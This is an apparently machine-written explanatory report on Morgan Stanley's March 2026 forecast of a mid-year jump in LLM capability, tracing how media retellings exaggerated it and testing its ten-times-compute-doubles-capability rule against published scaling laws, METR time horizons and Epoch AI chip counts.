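# Morgan Stanley's March 2026 Forecast of an AI Breakthrough by Mid-Year

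## What Morgan Stanley said and how it reached the public

In March 2026 the American investment bank Morgan Stanley told its clients to expect a sharp rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) models that would become visible between April and June. Its analysts expected this because the leading US developers had gathered about ten times as much computing power as they had used for their previous models, and more computing power had brought better models in the past. Within days news sites were reporting that an AI "breakthrough" was coming and that most of the world was not ready. They also repeated the bank's claims about electricity, jobs, prices and AI systems that improve themselves.

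Morgan Stanley advises companies, trades securities and manages money for wealthy clients. Its research department produces sell-side research, which is analysis for clients who trade through the bank. Most readers are fund managers, and the reports usually give a view on which shares to buy or avoid. Most reports require a client login, but a few are public. In *Mapping AI's Rate of Change*, Byrd, Weaver and colleagues (2026) sorted about 3,600 listed companies by how AI would affect them, and named shares that they thought investors had sold unfairly. On the first page, the bank discloses that it "does and seeks to do business with companies covered" in its research.

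Stephen Byrd, the lead analyst on that report and the bank's Global Head of Thematic and Sustainability Research, also presented the AI forecast to the public. Thematic analysts study trends that affect many industries, such as ageing populations or the spread of AI, while most of their colleagues follow single companies.

Byrd's forecast concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text and other data to produce text, code and actions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable models; Byrd spoke of a "big five", all American, without listing them. He based his estimate of capability on a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to the compute, data or size used in training. The bank's version, which this report calls the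 ten-for-two rule, is that ten times the training compute gives about twice the capability.

### From January to April 2026

On January 26, Morgan Stanley sent clients a list of ten predictions for 2026 (Byrd and Weaver, 2026, in *The World Through A Thematic Lens*). Much of what outsiders can learn about the report comes from machine-generated notes on a third-party website, so its exact wording is uncertain. According to those notes, the analysts expected investors to swing during the year between enthusiasm over "model breakthroughs", a phrase that may not be the analysts' own, and worry that adoption was not keeping pace. The notes give no date for a jump in the models' ability. The tenth prediction was that "Transformative AI" would start to push prices down in the second half of 2026, mainly in services. The notes also say the analysts thought they could be wrong if American models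 hit a "scaling wall", where ability levels off however much compute is used, or if Chinese developers kept pace through inventive methods.

The bank was no more definite in public about when the models would improve. In a podcast episode released the same day, Morgan Stanley's *Four Key Themes Shaping Markets in 2026* (2026), Byrd said the emphasis was moving to "non-linear improvement" and to the growing gap between what AI could do and what people used it for. Morgan Stanley's *Four Key Investment Themes for 2026* (2026), an article published the next day, described AI capabilities as continuing to expand "at a non-linear pace", but neither it nor the podcast gave a month.

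Morgan Stanley specified the months on February 27 in another episode of the podcast, *AI as New Global Power?* (2026). Asked what investors should watch, Byrd answered that "the big reveal for the United States should be somewhere between April and June". Byrd immediately called this "a bit of speculation based on tracking their chip purchases, their power access", and added that a couple of executives had mentioned roughly the same timing. The episode also limited the ten-for-two rule with the condition "if the scaling laws hold".

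Byrd also cited estimates of models' time horizons from the evaluator METR, which tests models on a set of tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length means the time a skilled person would need. Byrd said this figure had been doubling about every seven months and that the trend implied a little over eight hours, but a new American model had just reached about 15. At that rate of doubling, 15 hours is roughly six months ahead of schedule. Byrd described the figure as how long a model can "act independently", a common mistake, because the model may take far less time than a skilled person, or more.

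In an episode of February 10, Morgan Stanley had already predicted that the few American developers with ten times the compute would produce "models of unprecedented capability", and that Chinese models would not keep up because their makers lacked the training compute.

In the first week of March the bank held its annual Technology, Media and Telecom conference in San Francisco, where lab executives spoke to investors. Byrd went on stage there on March 5 for Morgan Stanley's *AI's Tangible Wins and Disruption* (2026). He called the "continued non-linear improvement of LLMs" perhaps the most important takeaway of the conference and said it would be evident "in the next several months". He still said ability would double if the scaling laws held, but now added, "we see every sign that they will". The claim about compute had become less specific. In February it was that the big five had assembled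 about ten times their earlier compute, and in March it was that "many of the labs" had increased theirs, by a factor of ten "in some cases".

The client note followed. "The market is not prepared for the non-linear increase in LLM capabilities," the analysts wrote in its best-known sentence, adding that they believed the increase "will become evident in April-June". Morgan Stanley has not made the full note public. Its date is uncertain by a few days, but journalists had it by March 12, when the business magazine Fortune drew on it for a report on the conference. *What will our kids do?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) closely paraphrased the analysts' prediction, saying they believed that "a non-linear jump in model capabilities will become evident" between April and June.

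Fortune ran a second article by the same journalist on March 13, and this one spread widely. *Morgan Stanley warns an AI breakthrough Is coming in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) opened by stating outright that a "massive AI breakthrough" was coming in the first half of the year. The article quotes no complete sentence from the bank, and its longest quotation from the analysts is "coin of the realm". Both Fortune articles end with a disclosure that the magazine's journalists "used generative AI as a research tool" and that an editor verified the information before publication. Fortune did not specify what the tool did. The magazine's paraphrases of the bank's views are therefore weaker evidence of what the analysts wrote than direct quotations would be.

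The earliest known page to print the note's key sentence word for word is Reid's (2026) *Morgan Stanley warns a major AI breakthrough will happen in 2026*, published on March 16 by Supercar Blondie, a website about cars and technology. Reid wrote that Morgan Stanley had warned clients the previous week. Reid credited Fortune for a benchmark score but did not explain where the sentence came from. The sentence is probably genuine, since Fortune's earlier paraphrase, published on March 12, has the same months and the same phrase, "will become evident".

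Morgan Stanley's *AI's Next Big Leap* (2026) restated the forecast on April 28, during the forecast period. The host, Tom Wigg, works in sales and, according to the bank's page, is not a member of the research department. Wigg told listeners that "things are about to get weird", and Byrd repeated the phrase. Wigg asked whether the new models amounted to Byrd's "bull case" playing out, and Byrd agreed. A bull case is the favourable scenario, while the base case is the one analysts think most likely. The March sentence had not been labelled a bull case. Byrd also gave new dates, now expecting "through the spring and summer" to see several models able to do a much larger share of the economy's work, more accurately and at very low cost.

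Low cost here refers to the price of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Developers charge by the token. Byrd estimated that a typical business use might save about an hour and a half of human work, worth $55, while a fairly complex task took tens of thousands of tokens at roughly $5 per million. At that price, the computing costs well under a dollar.

### How the wording changed

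Much of the shift toward certainty happened inside the bank, before journalists were involved. In February, the bank called its timing "a bit of speculation". Two weeks later, the only hedge in the note's quoted sentence was "in our view". By late April, the bank was calling the scaling law, which it had earlier treated as a condition, "very clear". A client who read only the note would have had little sense of how much the April-to-June timing depended on guesses about chip orders and power connections. The note may contain caveats that no one has quoted, as the January report apparently did.

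"Non-linear" is harder to pin down, because the bank used it in two ways. A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount every month. METR's time horizon, on the trend that Byrd cited, follows

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/7},$$

where $h_0$ is the starting value and $t$ is the time in months. From eight hours it would gain eight in the next seven months and 16 in the seven after that. This is non-linear all the way along, and there is no jump anywhere in it. Byrd and colleagues used the word in this sense in February, when they wrote that frontier models "are advancing at a non-linear pace", and so did Wigg in April, contrasting "linear terms" with "exponential improvement". But on February 27 Byrd saw "signs of non-linear improvement" in a result that had broken above METR's trend, and on March 5 worried aloud about what a "step change" would do to investors' nerves.

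The two senses of "non-linear" give very different forecasts. If the note meant only that ability would keep growing exponentially, it predicted that a years-old trend would continue, which was very likely to be right. Predicting a rise above the existing curve was riskier. The dates favour this second reading, because steady exponential growth would be no more evident in one quarter than another, though "become evident" might refer to investors finally noticing. After the window closed, Morgan Stanley's *Buying the AI Infrastructure Dip*, an article on the fall in AI shares up to July 24, again described capabilities as improving "at a non-linear pace".

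Fortune's first article changed "increase" to "jump", which is a fair description of a step change. Its second article called it a "breakthrough" and a "transformative leap". Byrd had used the word "breakthrough" on March 5, but for particular discoveries in recent cases where physicists and mathematicians had worked with AI on unsolved problems. Applied to the models expected that spring, the word suggests a single event of a new kind, whereas Byrd had described several companies releasing models about twice as capable as their previous ones. Lichtenberg's second article also refers to an "intelligence explosion", which many readers will know as a term for runaway self-improvement by machines. Byrd did not use that term in the podcasts of February 27, March 5 or April 28. On March 12, Lichtenberg wrote that laboratory executives were warning that progress would "surprise, and potentially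 shock, investors". On March 13, the word "potentially" was gone, and the executives were telling investors to brace for progress that will "shock" them.

In the quoted sentence, the unprepared party is "the market", which in a note to fund managers means investors and the share prices they set. Fortune's conference report likewise described a leap in capability that the analysts thought the market was "still not pricing in". The wider claim came from Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, who said at a summit in India in February that "the world is not prepared". Lichtenberg quoted Altman's remark on March 12. A day later, the headline of Reid's article credited Morgan Stanley with the view that "most of the world isn't ready", although the article's first paragraph referred to "most companies" and its quotation from the note to the market. The likeliest explanation is that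 the two warnings were conflated, though the unpublished parts of the note could contain a passage about the wider world.

The analysts may have meant only that the market is unprepared, in which case shares are mispriced and the bank's clients have a chance to trade. A claim that the world is unprepared would be about governments, schools and workers, on which a bank's equity analysts have no special authority. Even the narrower claim fits poorly with what Byrd had told the conference on March 5, that investors were "fast forwarding to very powerful AI" and had turned negative on its effects faster than expected.

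Later retellings departed further from the note. Tarawneh (2026), in *Morgan Stanley Just Warned the World*, a March 27 article for the accounting and consulting firm Crowe, announced a "historic, non-linear explosion in AI capability" and misquoted the note, replacing "LLM capabilities" with "AI capabilities" and omitting "in our view". AI Productivity's *Morgan Stanley Says AI Breakthrough Coming in First Half of 2026* expanded the note's reference to the market to "institutions, markets, and governments". The news site AlgeriaTech quoted the sentence correctly, but dated the note March 13, the date of Fortune's second article, and attributed the warning about the world to the bank.

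Readers' impressions of what Morgan Stanley believed also depended on which report they saw. Fortune's *Morgan Stanley predicts AI won't let you retire early* (2026), published on February 26, described a different study, in which the bank's analysts expected AI to change "job types, occupations, and needed skills" and to create new roles. Two weeks later, the magazine's account of the March note included a section headed "Jobs Are Already Disappearing".

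### The claims that can be tested

Seven claims in this material are definite enough to check. Some are the bank's own forecasts, while the one on self-improving AI comes from Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of the AI company xAI, whom the bank cited. The electricity claim is in gigawatts; one gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The bank's public statements do not specify what result would make any of the seven correct, so the last two columns of the table contain observable outcomes inferred from its wording.

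| Claim | Who made it, and when | Period | Would count as right | Would count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jump in the ability of American LLMs | Byrd, February 27 (Morgan Stanley); client note, March (Reid) | April to June 2026 | Models released by the end of June score clearly above the earlier trend on independent tests | New models stay on or below the trend, or the rise comes later |
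| Chinese laboratories fall behind for lack of chips | Byrd, February 10 (Morgan Stanley) and March 5 (Morgan Stanley) | No end date | The gap between the best American and Chinese models widens once the new American models are out | The gap holds steady or narrows |
| A US power shortfall for data centers | Byrd, March 5 (Morgan Stanley); 9 to 18 gigawatts in the March account (Lichtenberg) | Through 2028 | Data centers stand idle or unbuilt for want of electricity, even after gas turbines and other workarounds | Grid connections and workarounds cover the need |
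| Companies are cutting jobs because of AI | Executives and a survey by the bank, reported March 12 (Lichtenberg) | Already under way in March 2026 | Employment falls in the most exposed work, and other causes do not explain it | Losses are negligible, or have other causes |
| AI pushes down prices, mainly of services | Tenth prediction, January 26 (Byrd and Weaver) | Second half of 2026 | Prices fall quickly in at least some services that AI can perform | Prices of those services go on rising as before |
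| AI systems that improve themselves | Jimmy Ba, cited by the bank, March 13 (Lichtenberg) | As early as the first half of 2027 | By June 2027 an AI system does most of the work of building a more capable successor | People still do or direct the main steps at that date, though "as early as" leaves room for delay |
| Markets are unprepared | Client note, March (Reid) | Before the models of April to June 2026 | Share prices and profit forecasts move sharply when investors see the new models | Prices barely react, or had already adjusted |

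## Whether ten times the computing power doubles a model's ability

Byrd predicted a jump in ability by applying the rule that ten times the compute doubles a model's ability to the laboratories' extra compute. He repeated the rule in nearly the same words in February, March and April, but never named a test or unit for measuring whether one model was twice as capable as another. The only basis he gave, in Morgan Stanley's April episode, was a comparison of compute with capability over "the last couple of years".

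### The source of the rule

According to Lichtenberg, the analysts behind the March client note highlighted "a recent interview" in which Elon Musk, who runs xAI and Tesla, said that ten times the compute would in effect double a model's "intelligence". They thought the scaling laws behind this claim were holding. Lichtenberg did not identify the interview. Musk had made the claim by September 2025, on the technology and business podcast All-In. Wordspike's *Elon Musk on DOGE, Optimus, Starlink Smartphones, Evolving with AI* (2025), a machine-made summary of that conversation, lists "10x more compute will double the intelligence" among his direct quotations. That conversation took place about six months before the note, and Musk gives many interviews, so the analysts may have meant a more recent one.

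Musk's exact words are also uncertain. The same summary words the claim differently elsewhere, in one place as intelligence "roughly" doubling and in another as IQ doubling. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, with 100 as the average. The scale has no true zero, so an IQ of 200 does not represent twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 100. Doubling "intelligence" is also undefined unless someone specifies how to measure it.

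It is unclear whether the bank took the rule from Musk or cited him to support a figure its analysts had reached themselves. In April, Byrd described a pattern in recent models, which suggests the analysts reached the figure themselves. If so, they have data that would settle much of the argument, but Byrd did not present any in the podcasts.

### The arithmetic

Written as a formula, with $C$ for training compute, the rule is

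$$\text{capability} \propto C^{k}, \qquad 10^{k} = 2, \qquad k = \log_{10} 2 \approx 0.30.$$

This is a power law, meaning that multiplying compute by a given factor always multiplies capability by the same smaller factor. Doubling compute multiplies capability by $2^{0.30} \approx 1.23$, an increase of about 23%.

Wordspike summarizes Musk's claim as a "logarithmic relationship". Strictly speaking, that is a different law, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount of capability instead of multiplying it. The table compares the two laws, starting from a model that costs $100 million to train and assuming a constant price for compute.

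| Training compute | Cost of training | Capability under the ten-for-two rule | Capability under a logarithmic law with the same first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | $1 billion | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | $10 billion | 4 | 3 |
| 1,000 | $100 billion | 8 | 4 |
| 10,000 | $1 trillion | 16 | 5 |

The two laws give the same result for the first step, so the choice between them makes no difference to a forecast about a single generation of models, but it would matter a great deal to an investor valuing a decade of data-center construction.

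Returns to compute diminish under both. By the ten-for-two rule, a model with ten times the compute of its predecessor has only a fifth as much capability per unit of compute. For capability to double at regular intervals, compute must grow tenfold in each interval. If a laboratory's training compute grew by the same amount every year, from one unit in year 1 to ten in year 10, its models would become twice as capable over those years and would not double in capability again until year 100.

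The bank's term "non-linear" fits two different curves. Capability can grow exponentially over time, as Byrd and Wigg described, because laboratories multiply their compute year after year. But if ten times the compute doubles capability, each added unit of compute raises capability by less than the one before, so the curve of capability against compute flattens.

The rule also implies roughly how far above trend the new models should have been. Researchers have often estimated that training compute for the best models grows four to five times a year. At that pace, the rule implies that capability rises 52% to 62% in an ordinary year and doubles about every year and a half. In February, Byrd told Morgan Stanley's listeners that a handful of developers had ten times the compute "they had last year". Tenfold growth in a single year would double capability, making models about a quarter to a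 third more capable than an ordinary year's growth would. If a laboratory's previous large model was 18 months old, a successor with ten times the compute would be on trend.

Taken literally, the rule predicted models somewhat ahead of trend. The bank needed a further assumption to predict a jump that would startle investors. One possibility is that usefulness has a threshold, so that a company with no use for an AI agent that fails one time in five may find one that fails one time in ten very useful. That is plausible for many kinds of work, but it does not follow from the rule.

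### What the published scaling laws measure

The best-known published scaling laws describe the error a model makes when it predicts text, which is narrower than its overall ability. But Byrd's phrase "if the scaling laws hold" could suggest that researchers had published the doubling as a scaling law.

A language model learns by predicting the next token. At each point in a text it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 5% would have a loss of about 3.

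Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, which is small by later standards. They found that if a developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more text,

$$L \propto C^{-0.050}.$$

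Since $10^{-0.050} \approx 0.89$, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute ($2^{20}$). The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute with no sign of bending, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula that includes a floor:

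$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is their estimate of the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will go on. Only the other two terms are reducible. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that a developer should increase $N$ and $D$ in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute each grows by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2 times. The term for model size then shrinks by 32% and the term for data by 28%, which removes about 30% of the reducible loss.

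That percentage is much larger than Kaplan's 11%, but it applies only to the reducible loss, which is a small part of the total. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total to about 1.86, a drop of less than 4%.

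*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected these numbers by recovering 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and fitting the formula again. The original fit described the data badly, and its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early. With the corrected exponents, ten times the compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss. The new fit still supports the practical advice to scale model size and data together. But a strong team with hundreds of controlled experiments got an exponent noticeably wrong, which is a reason for caution about an exponent of 0.30 inferred from commercial models whose makers seldom disclose their compute.

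Neither law contains a quantity that could stand for "twice as capable". It can't mean halving the loss, because under Hoffmann's formula Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 can never fall below 1.69. The size of an improvement also depends on how it is expressed. If a model's loss falls by 11% from 3, the typical probability it gives to the correct token rises from 5% to 6.9%, an increase of almost 40%. Neither the 11% nor the 40% measures how much more of an accountant's work the model can do.

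The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces these laws as functions that researchers fit to test data, with results that vary from study to study. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls the scaling law "a local empirical model" because different experiments produce different slopes. Byrd's April phrase, "a very clear scaling law", suggests more certainty than there is in either textbook, even about the laws for loss.

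### Twice as capable at what?

A small change in loss can make a large difference in use. Chinchilla was trained with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. Hoffmann's formula gives it a loss less than 3% below Gopher's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of school and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. The small percentages in the scaling laws therefore neither refute nor support Byrd's claim, because there is no fixed relationship between a model's loss and its exam scores or its ability to do work.

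Another difficulty is that test scores have a maximum, so a score above 50% cannot double. Lichtenberg reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% on GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's on real work tasks. For that model, "twice as capable" could reasonably mean half as many failures, which would raise the score to 91.5%, or twice the odds of success, which would raise it to about 91%. Either would look like a small improvement on a chart.

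Low scores behave differently. According to the notes on Byrd and Weaver's January report, the analysts cited scores on GDPval, the best-known test of economic usefulness, of 24% for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 and 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that December. The score had roughly tripled in five months, though the models came from different companies. Under the ten-for-two rule, that increase would take about 37 times the compute. Compute is unlikely to explain most of the difference. More likely, GDPval scores rise fastest in the middle of the range, where many tasks are slightly too hard for a model, and different companies train for different kinds of work.

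Time horizons avoid the ceiling. They are in hours and have a true zero, so "twice as long" at least means something. They also give a very different answer from the ten-for-two rule. If training compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, it takes $12/\log_{10} g$ months to grow tenfold, which is about 20 months for $g = 4$ and 17 months for $g = 5$. With the seven-month doubling that Byrd cited, the time horizon rises over that period by

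$$2^{17/7} \approx 5.4 \quad \text{to} \quad 2^{20/7} \approx 7.2.$$

On this measure, ten times the compute goes with a roughly five- to sevenfold rise, about three times what the rule predicts. The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. If time horizons doubled every four months, the rise would be about 20- to 30-fold. The January notes cite a projection by the research group Epoch AI that training compute will grow by a factor of only 2.6 a year through 2030. At that growth rate, with time horizons doubling every seven months, the rise would be about 17-fold.

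All of these multiples are arithmetically correct, and a bank could have defended ten-for-six as easily as ten-for-two. But a task that takes a person twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard, or worth twice as much to an employer. The multiple depends mostly on the choice of measure, and the bank never publicly chose one.

### What improved along with compute

The time-horizon multiples come from comparing two trends, so they include gains from everything besides compute that improved during the same months. Those gains can be large, since Chinchilla beat Gopher with no additional compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that for a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, dividing compute in Chinchilla's way gave the same loss as 1.75 times the compute under Kaplan's recommendations. For a model as large as Google's PaLM, it gave the same loss as four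 times the compute.

In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), a podcast interview, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that such improvements together let a developer reach the same performance with about a third as much compute each year. As an example, he cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had just trained an equivalent of GPT-2 for about $700 and guessed that the original had cost around $100,000.

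Sevilla's figure allows a rough correction to the ten-for-two rule. In the year and a half that compute takes to grow tenfold, better algorithms are worth about another factor of five. If recent models doubled in capability over such a period, they did so on the equivalent of about 50 times the compute, and compute alone accounts for

$$10^{\,0.30/\log_{10} 50} \approx 1.5.$$

On that assumption, a laboratory that increased only its compute tenfold would get a model about 1.5 times as capable. The correction assumes that algorithms and compute are interchangeable, which is only approximately true, and that the bank's doubling figure is right.

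The published scaling laws leave out other changes entirely. Kaplan and Hoffmann studied the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Laboratories now follow that stage with extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. They also choose their data more carefully and let models work for longer before answering. These changes all raise time horizons and GDPval scores, but some barely affect the loss on ordinary text.

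Byrd's best example also gives little support to the ten-for-two rule. In the February episode of Morgan Stanley's podcast, he noted that the models released in early 2026 "were not trained on that kind of volume of compute". One of them was the model that had broken above METR's trend. Its result is good evidence that AI was progressing quickly, but the model nearly doubled the expected figure without the tenfold compute. Byrd introduced the expected figure with the words "if the scaling laws would hold", but METR's trend relates time horizons to the calendar and doesn't include compute.

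The bank could reasonably reply that a forecaster does not need to isolate the effect of compute, and this is probably the best defence of the ten-for-two rule. Algorithms and training methods were going to keep improving in 2026, and models with ten times the compute would benefit from those improvements too. A rule of thumb based on the gains from past generations could therefore still predict the next one well.

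If much of the gain per generation comes from better methods, however, a laboratory short of chips can still capture a large part of it. That would weaken the bank's forecast that Chinese laboratories would fall behind. Byrd told the bank's conference in March that, chips aside, they had "everything else they need". The January notes on Byrd and Weaver describe Chinese models as excelling through innovations in architecture "rather than raw compute".

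### Whether scaling could hit a wall

According to the notes on the January report, the analysts named a "scaling wall" as a key risk and expected AI infrastructure shares to do badly if American models hit it. By March, according to Lichtenberg, they thought the scaling laws were holding firm. The notes do not record what the analysts would have counted as evidence of a wall.

An analyst quoted in Morningstar's October 2025 article *The AI bubble is 17 times the size of the dot-com frenzy* said that if a developer releases a model that cost ten times more, probably with 20 times the compute, "and it's not much better than what's out there, then we've hit a wall". This is a good test because the two sides expect different results. If ten times the compute doubles a model's ability, 20 times the compute should make it about two and a half times as capable.

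The analyst thought that LLMs had already reached their limits. That judgment was premature, since within five months GPT-5.2 had scored 71% on GDPval and GPT-5.4 had scored 83%. Those scores don't measure how much the extra compute contributed, so a sceptic could still argue that extra compute had stopped helping and that the gains came from other improvements. But that is a much narrower claim than the analyst's.

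A more careful case for a plateau starts from the lack of a theory. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), which tries to supply one, says the reason the loss follows a power law "remains unclear". Without a reason, nobody can calculate where the pattern ends. A critic of deep learning writing in Fortune (2025) compared the scaling laws to Moore's law, the trend in chip production that held for decades and then arguably slowed. The critic also objected that predicting the next word is not the same as deep comprehension.

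The supply of text is a more concrete worry. Under Hoffmann's law, a developer with ten times the compute needs about 3.2 times as much training text. By one of the paper's estimates, a trillion-parameter model needs 26.5 trillion tokens, and a ten-trillion-parameter model needs 292 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues expected their results to apply to other collections of text only if the model sees each passage once. Good human writing is finite, so at some scale developers must repeat text, use worse text or generate their own, and then the fitted law no longer strictly applies. Hoffmann and colleagues also found a slight curve in their results at the larger end of their experiments, which makes projections from very small models inaccurate.

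The main argument for continued scaling is that the scaling laws have held when extrapolated. In one of their three sets of experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues used training budgets of up to $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations. They then applied their findings to a budget almost 200 times larger, and Chinchilla outperformed Gopher and other much bigger models, as they had predicted. Supporters also have an answer to the worry about training text. Reinforcement learning generates its own training material from tasks, and by September 2025, according to Wordspike's summary, xAI was spending large amounts of compute on checking and rewriting the text that its models learn from. The objection about comprehension was stronger when models could do little besides produce fluent prose. A model whose work experts rate as highly as a professional's on most GDPval tasks is useful whether or not one calls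 what it does comprehension.

On balance, the evidence suggests that more compute will keep producing better models, at least over the next few increases. It gives much less support to the claim that ten times the compute doubles a model's ability, which depends on a measure of ability Byrd did not name and on improvements the rule does not mention.

Progress could also slow even if the scaling laws hold. If capability doubles each time compute grows tenfold, each doubling would take about two years and five months at the 2.6-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's projection. Byrd had described a tenfold increase within about a year. According to the notes on Byrd and Weaver's report, the same projection has the largest training runs drawing between 4 and 16 gigawatts by 2030. The supply of chips and electricity may therefore limit the models before a scaling wall does.

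## Counts of chips and electricity

Byrd estimated the laboratories' compute by tracking their chip purchases and access to power. Other researchers use similar evidence and publish their calculations. Their figures allow a fairly good check of the tenfold claim for whole companies, but a much rougher one for any single model.

### What the American laboratories had

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) has the most detailed independent figures. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents, comparing each chip's rated operations per second with those of the H100, an Nvidia data-center chip. The totals cover research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

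| Laboratory | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

SpaceXAI is Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. These are presumably Byrd's "big five".

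OpenAI has the clearest record of growth. It disclosed that its data centers had about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years, faster than its electricity use, because newer chips do more work per watt. Anthropic started lower and grew faster. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Anthropic at about 209,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.19 million a year later, 5.7 times as many.

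Neither company, then, is likely to have had "10 times the compute they had last year", as Byrd said on February 10. For OpenAI, even the bottom of Epoch AI's range for 2024 and the top of its range for 2025 give less than eightfold growth. Byrd's February 27 comparison of current models with "prior LLMs" is more plausible, because a laboratory's previous large model may be well over a year old. At its average pace, OpenAI's total compute took about 20 months to grow tenfold. Epoch AI also found that the record for the largest single AI data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is equivalent to a tenfold rise in 23 months. Both rates are close to the usual pace for training runs, which Epoch AI puts at about fivefold a year since 2020, so a tenfold increase over the previous large model would be roughly on trend.

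The machine-made notes on Byrd and Weaver's January report are more specific, with the top five US developers reaching more than 25,000 exaFLOPs (billion billion operations per second) for model training. Epoch AI's totals for the five laboratories add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or some 12,000 exaFLOPs in 8-bit arithmetic. If the laboratories' compute kept quadrupling every year, it would have doubled to about 25,000 exaFLOPs by the middle of 2026, which fits the bank's April-to-June window surprisingly well, though the match may be luck. The notes don't include a date or the number format, and a chip's rated speed roughly halves in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's total also includes chips that serve users, while the bank's figure is for training alone.

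### From a company's chips to a single model

An AI laboratory uses only some of its chips to train any one model. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for inference and half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company could therefore put ten times as much compute into its next model without owning ten times as many chips, if it ran fewer experiments. It could also own ten times as many chips and use most of them to serve customers.

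The size of the largest sites gives a rough ceiling. A training run's compute is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed achieved in practice, times the duration. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 470,000 H100 equivalents by late December 2025. Assuming 40% of rated speed and a run of 100 days, it could have performed

$$470{,}000 \times 1.98 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{27}$$

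operations by early April, or half that in 16-bit arithmetic. The largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate is that of Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$. A laboratory could therefore have trained a model for spring 2026 with three to six times the compute of Grok 4 at one site. Ten times would have needed a longer run or several sites working together. A company whose previous model was much smaller than Grok 4 could have managed a tenfold increase over its own past.

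Nobody outside the companies knows whether any of them did. Since early 2025, Epoch AI has had little data on the training compute of closed models, whose makers keep the parameters private. Some outsiders guess from the hardware. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, starts from a figure of about $10^{27}$ operations for the text-prediction stage of the largest 2026 models and suggests that Anthropic's Mythos might have ten trillion parameters. That number of operations would be about twice Grok 4's total, before any reinforcement learning.

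Even the company totals rest on little public disclosure. Of the five companies, only OpenAI has published its computing capacity over time in units of electrical power. The main evidence for Anthropic's 2025 total is a memo to investors from OpenAI, its competitor, which estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips but do not disclose how many go to their AI laboratories rather than to cloud customers and the systems that choose advertisements.

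The tenfold claim is plausible for some laboratories if the comparison is with their previous large model, but no public evidence confirms it for all five. Byrd's March version, "in some cases 10 x", was the most defensible.

### Chinese laboratories with fewer chips

Byrd used the same reasoning about compute to forecast that Chinese models would fall behind. In February Byrd added that they were "quite excellent" as low-cost solutions for many practical business uses, so the forecast was about the most capable models and did not rule out Chinese commercial success.

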